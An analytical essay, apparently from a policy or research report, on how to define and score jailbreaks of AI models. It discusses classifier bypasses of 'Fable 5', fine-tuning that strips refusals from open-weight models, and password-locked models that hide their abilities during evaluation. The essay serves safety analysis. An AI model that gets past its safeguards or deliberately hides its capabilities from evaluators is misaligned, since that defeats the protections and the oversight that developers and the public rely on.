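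Refusal training is one of Anthropic's safeguards, so talking a model out of its refusal bypasses a safeguard, even if the company relies more on its classifiers. This weakens one possible defense of the distinction, that Amazon's researchers got past a classifier whereas Pliny only got past the model's own refusals. It is also uncertain which safeguard Amazon's researchers met first. Moussouris says that "Fable 5 refused", but users can't always tell a refusal from a classifier block.

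Anthropic can also move the margin. The new cyber classifier extended it further into ordinary debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update that made the biology classifier trigger on many fewer harmless requests than at launch. A biologist who reworded a blocked question in June may have committed a minor jailbreak, but could perhaps have asked the original question after the update.

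### The demand for a model that cannot be jailbroken

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a commercial model, the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by every leading developer. The company said that every safeguard in use is vulnerable to some non-universal jailbreak, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually. Nobody has published the standard that the government was applying, so Anthropic may have been answering a demand that officials never made. But its claim about what developers can currently achieve has good support.

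Some of the support comes from FAR.AI, which tested four leading models with attacks built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. Finding a working universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200 on each. Yet five days after FAR.AI published these results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he presumably saw no conflict, since the jailbreak came from a different method than FAR.AI's search of known techniques. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 therefore doesn't show that none exists.

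Given the cost figures, it would probably be more useful for a regulator to ask how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, and how quickly the developer can notice and respond to one in use, than to require perfection. Anthropic describes its own strategy in similar terms. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and catch successful attacks through monitoring. The company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring, even though doing so harms its relations with them.

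But the impossibility of perfect safeguards can be a reason for caution as well as for leniency. If someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, a developer has to assume that a member of the public will gain access to whatever the safeguards were meant to block. That may be acceptable for a model with modest abilities, but it could justify delaying the general release of a model with the abilities that Anthropic claims for Mythos. Anthropic's reply has to rely more on its monitoring and speed of response than on the strength of its safeguards.

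### Scoring severity

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a common scale that developers and governments could use to discuss how serious a jailbreak is. It wrote the July draft in consultation with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and the draft covers only cybersecurity. The five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels run from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

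An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain (G) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth (B) is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
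- Ease of weaponisation (W) is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability (D) is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets 0.

The calculation then runs as follows:

If G = 0, the level is CJS-0 and scoring stops.

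If G > 0, the provisional level = f(G + B + W + D), where f converts the total into a level.

The final level ≥ the provisional level.

Assessors can raise the result but never lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, or if a single output is dangerous enough on its own. The second reason is needed because a jailbreak that scores 4 on capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, even though the first might have given someone an unknown critical flaw in very widely used software.

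Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a zero there overrides them. In the Amazon case, the technique worked on more than one flaw, which raises its breadth, and news sites have since published the wording, which raises its discoverability. The manual steps that Moussouris describes would lower its ease of weaponisation. These scores don't count if the capability gain is zero, as Anthropic's test on weaker models implies, but they would all count if an assessor gave it a 1. The rating therefore depends on one judgement about what other tools can do, which for now the developer makes.

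Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, and the model had found it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken present-day model did the same thing, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because Log4Shell is now public and every scanner detects it.

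This is sensible for a measure of danger, because an attacker who can run a free scanner gains nothing by tricking a chatbot into doing the same job. But it causes a problem when the other tools are AI models. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try the next. If assessors count a poorly protected rival as an existing tool, weak safeguards at one company lower the assessed severity of jailbreaks at all the others. Every developer could then truthfully say that its bypass added nothing, even as the ability became available everywhere.

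### The industry's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework for cyber jailbreaks. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). They include both the company that reported the Fable bypass and the company that had to respond to it, but not the maker of Grok, on which FAR.AI found the most universal jailbreaks.

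Ferreira compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Kumari lists its four factors, which closely follow Anthropic's.

| Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0, as Kumari describes it |
|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far beyond existing tools the user gets | Capability gain: what new or restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks |
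| Breadth: how many distinct tasks the technique works on | Capability scope: how broad or powerful the unlocked capability is |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort an attack takes | Ease of deployment: how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Ease of discovery: how easily others can find and reproduce it |

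The words "new or restricted" could affect how the Amazon bypass scores. Reviewing code for security flaws was not a new capability in June, but Fable restricted it, so the bypass might score above zero if restricted capabilities count. However, a newspaper's summary is weak evidence for the exact wording, and the Forum may well intend to compare jailbreaks with existing tools, as Anthropic does. The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December.

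Neither framework settles who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed Anthropic's draft, but they also want developers to let an independent expert hear appeals, and eventually an outside body to receive and grade reports. Such a system would give more work to organisations like FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, but their complaint doesn't depend on that interest. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to the company behind Grok in October 2025, with evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

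### Whether a bypass that yields nothing new is a jailbreak

In its reply to SecurityWeek, Anthropic assumed that a bypass is a jailbreak only if it yields meaningful, dangerous help. This view has some merit. Developers block harmless requests inside the safety margin so that small failures don't matter, and it seems perverse to count every such failure as a breach. Calling something a jailbreak also has consequences. In June, a reported jailbreak was enough to close a product used around the world. If the term covers a chatbot repeating an encyclopaedia entry, officials can't use it to decide when to act.

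These are good reasons for officials to want to know how severe a jailbreak is, but weak grounds for making severity part of the definition. In software security, a flaw with a low CVSS score is still a vulnerability, and people can agree that it exists while they argue over whether to fix it this week. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recommends that AI developers learn from two decades of such scoring. Anthropic's July draft also separates whether something is a jailbreak from how severe it is, as in its present-day Log4Shell example.

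The premise also makes the label depend on other companies' products. Suppose a prompt gets Fable to find a type of flaw that no other model can. Under Anthropic's June standard, that could well be a jailbreak. A month later, a competitor releases a model that finds such flaws for anyone who asks. The same prompt still gets the same output past the same classifier, but it no longer counts as a jailbreak, and a developer could drop it from its records without fixing anything. A severity score should reflect the change in danger, but the prompt bypasses Fable's safeguard just as it did before.

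A third difficulty is that if only dangerous output could prove a jailbreak, testers would have to produce some before a developer took them seriously. Amazon's researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities, as careful testers should, so that they could show a barrier had failed without finding new ways to attack anyone.

It is better to call something a jailbreak when a person deliberately gets around a safeguard and the model then does what the safeguard was blocking, and to grade the harm separately. By that standard, the Amazon researchers did jailbreak Fable 5 if Moussouris's account of the order of their requests is right, though on the public evidence the severity was very low. If so, the officials were right that a bypass had occurred, but little public evidence justifies the scale of their response. A programmer who asks Fable to fix some code without having met a refusal has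 not jailbroken it, so this definition preserves most of what Moussouris wanted to protect. In Pliny's screenshots, any answer that Fable itself gave after being talked out of a refusal would count as a jailbreak, however mundane the answer, but Anthropic hasn't said publicly which answers those were.

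## Whether access to the weights is jailbreaking

The Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting, while those safeguards were still running on Anthropic's side. Someone who has a model's weights can instead run it without classifiers and train it until it stops refusing. Many people call this jailbreaking too, but whether they should depends partly on which safeguards remain at each level of access.

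### What each level of access leaves in place

Users of a chat app have the least control, because they can change only what they type. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, and the customer usually writes the system prompt. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. Open-weight developers publish the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Claude 4 as an example of a model with API access, GPT-5 as one that customers can fine-tune, and Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as models that anyone can download.

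| Access | What the user can change | Safeguards that still operate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | The wording of messages | System prompt, refusal training, classifiers, account controls, monitoring |
| API | Also the system prompt | Refusal training, classifiers, account controls, monitoring |
| Fine-tuning service | Also the weights of a private copy, through training that the developer runs | Classifiers, account controls, monitoring; refusal training may weaken |
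| Full weights | Everything | Refusal training, until someone removes it, and the effects of any data filtering |

Even moving from a chat app to the API can remove a safeguard. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and planned to fix the training in later models. A company that builds its own app on the API doesn't get the updated prompt, so it has to write similar instructions to get the same protection.

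Fine-tuning services let customers change a model's weights without having a copy of them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same kind of fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. The paper concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the more fundamental weakness. This is right about refusal training, which is equally fragile in both kinds of model, but the paper leaves out the other defences available to a closed model's developer. Because the developer runs the training, it can inspect the examples, keep its classifiers on afterwards and close the customer's account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the fairer comparison that closed models have the problem too, but removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

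Developers can release classifiers alongside open weights, and some users will want them. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that anyone who runs the model can easily switch them off.

### One word or several

Van hamme argues in *Jailbreaking* that the word should cover both prompting and changes to a model's internals. He treats jailbreaking as the attacker's goal and prompting as only one way to reach it. Attackers take the easiest route, and he thinks changing the internals is often easier than prompting, because the change lasts while a prompt may fail after the developer's next update. Malware does the same harm to its victims however the attacker got a model to help write it. A company that considered only prompts would also overlook the thousands of open-weight models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.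 MITRE's definition, which includes changes to the weights, presumably rests on similar reasoning.

The results are less alike than this argument requires. When someone talks Fable 5 out of a refusal, as Anthropic says Pliny did, the classifiers still check the conversation. A retrained copy answers everyone who uses it, and nothing checks its answers unless the person running it adds a safeguard.

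Another difference is that a prompt-based bypass has to fool the classifier or model assessing the request at that moment. Someone running downloaded weights has no classifier to fool. Refusal training is harder to categorize, because it comes with the download and keeps working until someone trains it away. But a person who trains it away never has to get a particular request past it, because the changed model no longer screens requests that way.

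*Open Technical Problems* uses "jailbreaks" for prompts and "tamper" for changes to the weights, and it is better to separate the two. Jailbreaking would then mean getting past a safeguard that is still assessing requests, not deleting the safeguard or running the model without it.

### The same weights with and without permission

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why a missing safeguard can't be enough to make something a jailbreak. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials, while Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for Fable because the classifiers fired so consistently that it expected Fable to perform almost exactly like Opus.

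The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so neither figure is a success rate against real targets. Still, the gap between them is roughly what a jailbreaker of Fable would hope to gain, and approved Mythos users get it without a jailbreak.

The permission covers only some subjects. At launch, Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a version with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber ones left in place. A biologist in that programme who asks about gene therapy is using the model as agreed, but one who disguises a request for exploit code to get it past the cyber classifier is jailbreaking the model, even though the weights are the same.

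### Consent, ownership and licences

The developer's consent doesn't determine whether something is jailbreaking. The researchers who submit jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne have Anthropic's consent and are still jailbreaking it, while using a model in a way its developer hasn't consented to isn't necessarily jailbreaking.

The opposite case reportedly occurred in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. They reportedly used it regularly, though not for cyberattacks.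 Anthropic said it was investigating the claim. If the reports are right, the company's access controls failed, but neither outlet describes anyone tricking the model or a classifier. Security teams have for decades used the term "unauthorised access", which accurately describes this case.

Developers can also consent to give outsiders far more control over a model than any jailbreaker has. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators treat the model as a black box and get little information about it. At the highest, they get white-box access, which lets them study the model's internals.

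Ownership, which the comparison with phones suggests as a test, can separate cases that differ legally but not technically. A Llama user has a copy of the model on their own computer, whereas a Fable user has only an account. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The thieves could then retrain the model in the same way as someone who had downloaded Llama legally, although a court would see the two cases very differently.

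Licence terms have a similar limitation, and developers struggle to enforce them. Meta's licence prohibited military uses of its open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the models' alleged military use as a sign that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. A user can also break such a licence without jailbreaking anything, since a model may summarise military documents without refusing. Consent, ownership and licences help determine whether someone has wronged the developer or broken the law, but they are a poor guide to what happened to the safeguards.

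### Three test cases

A person who downloads a model and retrains it not to refuse comes closest to jailbreaking without prompting, because they deliberately remove a safeguard the developer installed. MITRE calls such copies "jailbroken" or "uncensored", and "jailbroken" is an understandable description of the model. But if the person uploads the copy and someone else downloads it and asks for malware in plain words, that second person hasn't jailbroken anything, because the copy had no refusals left to get past. Most users of these models are probably in that position.

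Whether something counts as jailbreaking can't depend only on the resulting model. A company could take a base model, which has never had refusal training, and train it as an assistant without teaching it to refuse. It would end up with much the same model as someone who strips the refusals from a finished assistant, but it wouldn't have jailbroken anything, because its model never had refusals to remove.

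A base model may still have another kind of safeguard if its developer filtered hazardous documents out of the pretraining data. Someone could undo that protection by training the model on the missing material, but they would be teaching it something new. *Open Technical Problems* similarly distinguishes fine-tuning open models to remove safeguards from fine-tuning them to add harmful capabilities.

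Anthropic made the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 itself, so nobody bypassed a safeguard when experts used an early version of it to test how far the model could assist with chemical and biological weapons. On a small fraction of the biology tasks, this version considered refusing or not trying very hard. It generally helped anyway, sometimes after writing that an AI shouldn't cooperate with misuse. A tester who reworded a task to get past that hesitation would be doing what a jailbreaker does, but wouldn't be bypassing a safeguard, because the hesitation was left over from training and Anthropic wanted it gone.

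### What depends on the word

The most practical difference is whether the developer can repair the flaw. Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report by adding a new classifier for every Fable user. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version of its model, but it can't change or recall copies already downloaded. Tougher refusal training would offer only limited protection, because enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. According to *Open Technical Problems*, practical anti-tampering methods can at best make harmful retraining sufficiently laborious. Calling an open-weight model "jailbroken" may therefore lead readers to expect a fix that the developer can't make.

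The word "jailbreaking" also affects how people interpret safety tests. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. This was probably due in large part to the classifiers. If Anthropic published the same weights, we could infer little from this test about what a downloader could do, because downloaders wouldn't have to run the classifiers.

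Testing an open-weight model without classifiers, as Artificial Analysis does, is much better. It measures how the model responds to someone who downloads it and only prompts it, which matters because many users won't bother to retrain it. But a model with a perfect score could still lose its refusals after an afternoon of fine-tuning. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes can be enough. Testing how a model behaves after retraining requires retraining it, as OpenAI did in a worst-case study of its own open-weight models, using a method it called "malicious fine-tuning".

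Responsibility is harder to assign for a retrained open-weight model. When a prompt gets past Fable's classifiers, the user is responsible for the attempt and Anthropic for the safeguard that failed. With a retrained model, the developer, the person who removed the refusals, the site that hosts the copy and the eventual user all contributed. Developers who publish weights today know that some people will remove the refusals, so they have a poor excuse for relying on them, even though somebody else removed them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* lists several experiments of this kind on Llama 2, a model from 2023, including one that cost less than $200 in computing.

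### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, question the assumption that a model can be safe or unsafe on its own. They concentrate on misuse that needs no jailbreak. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that asks someone to click on a link. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Because attackers can always withhold the context that makes a request harmful, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where the harm occurs, such as in email scanners.

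They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also accept that closed models may have one real safety advantage, because the developer can review hundreds of queries from one account and spot a pattern that no single query reveals. Otherwise, they suspect that open and closed releases may differ less in safety than people assume, and they want the two compared separately for each kind of misuse.

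Anthropic's handling of biology in 2026 supports part of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that no one could be sure a model wouldn't help bioterrorists unless it refused all bioengineering requests. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 went to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, which is close to a blanket refusal. Anthropic gave researchers their access back by checking who they were, which is the kind of context that the weights lack.

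Their claim that a model adds little is less convincing now. In 2024 they could reply to fears about bioweapons that the information was readily available online and that finding it wasn't the hard part. In Anthropic's chemical weapons trial, seven chemists with Mythos 5 did significantly better than three who had only the internet. The trial was tiny and tested only written plans, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. The plans also still faced practical obstacles that the model couldn't solve. But Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Context may determine whether a given answer does harm, but the surrounding safeguards have more harm to prevent when the model is more capable.

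Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor never called work on models useless. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, similarly recommends defence-in-depth across the training data, the weights and the surrounding system.

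Data filtering is the best candidate for a safeguard that belongs to the model itself. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, an attacker can't get the answer by hiding the context, and the protection remains when someone downloads the weights. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly than changes that fine-tuning can reverse, although it calls the techniques as a whole immature. Filtering still faces Narayanan and Kapoor's original difficulty, because much of the knowledge a weapon-maker needs is also ordinary biology. *Position* lists this as an open problem.

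Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That could work for a company that offers a retrained Llama to paying customers, but not for a person who runs the same model at home, where nobody else sees the questions.

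## What it means for a model to have a capability it does not show

Removing the refusals from a downloaded model is dangerous only if the model can then do the dangerous things it used to refuse. Two models might decline a request in identical words, even though one could have written a competent answer and the other only nonsense. Saying that a refusing model "has" a capability is therefore a claim about what it would do in other circumstances, and the claim depends on which circumstances count.

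### Why a low score doesn't prove inability

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence from performance, following work by Noam Chomsky in 1965. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who knows nothing may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use these examples, then define the two terms without assuming that machines know things as people do. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that AI researchers are quick to suspect a good score but tend to take a bad one at face value.

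A competent model can score badly for several reasons. One is that the test demands an extra skill. In an experiment described by Millière and Rathkopf, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence, without asking anything. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. A model may also have too little room to compute. It may fail a hard problem when it has to answer immediately, but solve it when allowed to write out the steps. A model's own mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Small models trained on clock arithmetic had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still spoiling their results on new problems.

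*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance in its answers to prompts. This works well for grammar, where a researcher can compare the probabilities of a correct sentence and an incorrect one. It is less useful for a task like writing an exploit, which takes many steps and has many acceptable solutions.

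Refusal resembles Millière and Rathkopf's third case, though they don't discuss it as a cause of failure, because something other than the model's skill at the task determines the output. This comparison needs care, because if we could blame any failure on interference, we could credit a model with any ability, however often it failed. A single success isn't enough to show that a model has an ability either, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

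### The conditional account

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability*, adapt an old idea from philosophy, that someone who would succeed at something if they tried is able to do it. To illustrate the difficulties, they imagine Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. In bad light he may fail even if he can tell them apart. He may also sort every vase correctly when he can't, because he has memorised the labels or because the forgeries happen to be the shabbiest vases in the room.

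They think that most AI researchers work with a simpler definition, on which a model can do a task if it reliably does so under some set of conditions. The trouble is that the conditions can do the work. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore put a condition inside the definition:

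A model can do a task if and only if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds across test questions when its output is best explained as aimed at that task.

M is the model, defined as its weights and architecture. φ is the task, and B is everything else that affects the output, including the prompt, the method for picking tokens and any filters. "Directed at φ" replaces "trying" and doesn't require the model to have intentions or a will.

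They offer a behavioural test. An output is directed at a task if it changes when the relevant part of the question changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. A model that is adding should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model told to say 57 fails this test. A model that always tries to add passes even if it is often wrong, because the test is whether it attempts the task.

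Under Harding and Sharadin's method, evaluators discard refusals instead of marking them wrong, because a refusal isn't an attempt. Suppose a model receives 100 chemistry questions, refuses 80 and answers 18 of the other 20 correctly. Its ordinary score of 18% is a fair measure of how often it helps, but its 90% score on the questions it attempted is a better guide to its ability. The 90% could still mislead, because the model may have refused the hardest questions. Harding and Sharadin similarly advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

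The behavioural test has other weaknesses, some of which its proponents acknowledge. In a task such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there may be nothing irrelevant to vary. They also accept that behaviour may not settle what an output is directed at, and that researchers may have to examine the model's internal computations. A model that deliberately gives mediocre answers would be a particularly hard case, because its answers could respond to the details of each question just as sincere ones would, and evaluators would then count them as honest failures.

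*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about what it would mean for a model to possess something like reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to show patterns of behaviour that resemble it. The conditional account avoids much of this problem because it is a claim about what the model would output under other conditions, which is also what someone worried about jailbreaking needs to know.

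### How reliable, and with whose help

A program that picked every token at random would have some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of any theorem. Harding and Sharadin use such a program to show why one success isn't enough to establish a capability, but they don't set a general threshold for reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) expresses reliability in terms of P(q), the probability that a model solves problem q. If P(q) is almost zero, the problem is effectively out of reach. If P(q) is at least some chosen value δ, the model can solve the problem reliably and not just by a lucky guess. If P(q) is in between, the model solves the problem only some of the time.

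The right value of δ for a harmful ability depends on what the user can check. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 100, this is more than 99%. Someone asking for exploit code can run each version and keep one that works, so a 5% success rate may be nearly as useful to them as a perfect one. A novice asking for chemistry instructions usually can't tell the five or so good answers from the bad ones. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, a single case may be cause for concern.

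In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability when it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses one if it would exhibit it for some "reasonable" prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability it is supposed to test. It is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words like a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt, because the model could then look up the answers.

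By this standard, the Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 a fair prompt. They asked it to fix the code without telling it where the flaws were, so the model had to find them itself. Most role-play prompts are also fair, since a fictional setting doesn't give the model any knowledge of chemistry. But when an expert corrects the model's mistakes over a long conversation, the final answer shows what the expert and the model can do together, and perhaps little about what a novice could get from the model alone.

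Harding and Sharadin's condition also helps explain what different prompts do. Putting a few solved examples in a prompt partly shows the model which task to attempt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes the model more likely to succeed once it tries. On their account, a jailbreak prompt mainly gets the model to attempt a task it would otherwise decline. If so, the prompt shouldn't make the model any better at the task, and a model that lacked the skill will still fail when it tries.

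### The packed glass

A well-known philosophical example of an ability that is prevented from showing is a fragile glass wrapped in packing material, a case raised by Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird. The glass survives being struck, yet most people would say it is still fragile. This conflicts with the simplest analysis, on which a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Johnston called the packing a mask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) contrasts masks with finks, which remove the disposition itself at the moment of testing. One example is a device that detects when something is about to touch a live wire and makes the wire dead just in time.

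Safety classifiers closely fit the packed-glass example. Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that catches every harmful output of some kind. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability, which the filter masks, while the model and filter together lack it. Fable 5 is close to a real example. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, so those weights can produce the Firefox attacks that Mythos produced in Anthropic's tests, but Fable's classifiers normally block them.

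Some philosophers deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say it is disposed only to break when struck *without the packing*. For AI models this disagreement is mostly about wording. Both sides can agree that Fable's weights would produce the attacks without the classifiers and that the product normally won't. They differ over whether to say the weights have that ability while the classifiers are in place. Specifying whether a claim is about the weights or the product avoids the problem.

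Refusal training is a harder case because it changes the model's weights. It might leave the ability intact and only block its use, as packing protects a glass that is still fragile. Or it might reduce the ability itself, as tempering makes a glass much harder to break by heating it and cooling it quickly. We can't tell which from the fact that the training changes the weights.

Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask its dispositions. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* describes a dispute in which Choi rejects all internal masks and finks, while others accept some of them. If Choi is right, a model that refuses a request isn't disposed to answer it. But it could still be disposed to answer when asked in another way, which is enough to make a jailbreak possible. A refusal differs from a fink in at least one respect, because the model's weights don't change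 while it writes the refusal.

Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, reinforcement learning from human ratings changes how often a model tries to use them but not whether it succeeds when it tries. Developers use this training to teach refusals, among other things. Harding and Sharadin reason that it adjusts the weights much less than earlier training did, and that the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. They add that a little further training undoes it and the right prompts get around it.

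These reasons are good for something like hate speech, which takes little skill to write, but weaker for a long technical task. New abilities increasingly come from post-training, so we can no longer safely assume that post-training leaves a model's skills mostly unchanged. A prompt that gets past a refusal also shows only that the model will attempt the task, not that it can complete it.

Harding and Sharadin also raise an objection to their own account. Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the training had removed the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed *if* it tried. One repair is to require that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model. They suggest measuring this by the probability the model gives to outputs that would count as taking the action.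 If the probability of all such outputs were negligible, the model would lack the ability.

That fix is reasonable for a closed model, because users can only send it prompts. It is too lenient for an open-weight model, because someone could retrain the model to make those outputs likely again. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own definition, which excludes capabilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. Whether a perfectly refusing model is as safe as an incapable one therefore depends on who can change its weights.

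### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers don't know in advance what an ordinary refusing model could do. If they try to draw out an ability, which is called elicitation, and get poor answers, either the model lacks the ability or their method is bad. Greenblatt and colleagues dealt with this by building what they called password-locked models, whose hidden abilities they had put there themselves.

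They trained each one on two kinds of example:

{(question, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + question + password, strong answer)}

The weak answers came from a much smaller model. After training, the locked model performed well if the password was in the prompt and otherwise imitated the smaller model's weak answers. Its score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover. The researchers then tried to recover that ability by fine-tuning the model without using the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

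Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that called for longer answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the letter of a correct answer carries so little information. One solved programming problem can't plausibly teach a model to program, so the model must already have had most of the skill. This argument gets weaker as the number of examples grows.

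Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and fine-tuning on one locked ability could unlock others that had different passwords. But training on a subject outside the locked set did little to restore performance.

Bad demonstrations were a more serious limitation. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often did much worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of anyone available to write demonstrations.

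Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, without demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code criticism when the locked model's starting answers were good enough. The results were worse in maths when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because it found so few correct solutions that there was little to reward. An evaluator who saw only the maths result might have concluded that the model was bad at maths, even though the password would have unlocked better performance.

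The experiment proves that a model can have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal, but it doesn't prove that a model that refuses a request has such an ability. A password lock may be a simple rule inside the network, easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained most of their models to be good at the hidden tasks shortly before locking them, which may have made those skills unusually easy to recover. In a separate test on tiny models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added later. Greenblatt and colleagues note that when fine-tuning reverses safety training, it isn't always clear whether it reveals a capability the model still had or teaches it again.

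### When the hiding is harder to notice

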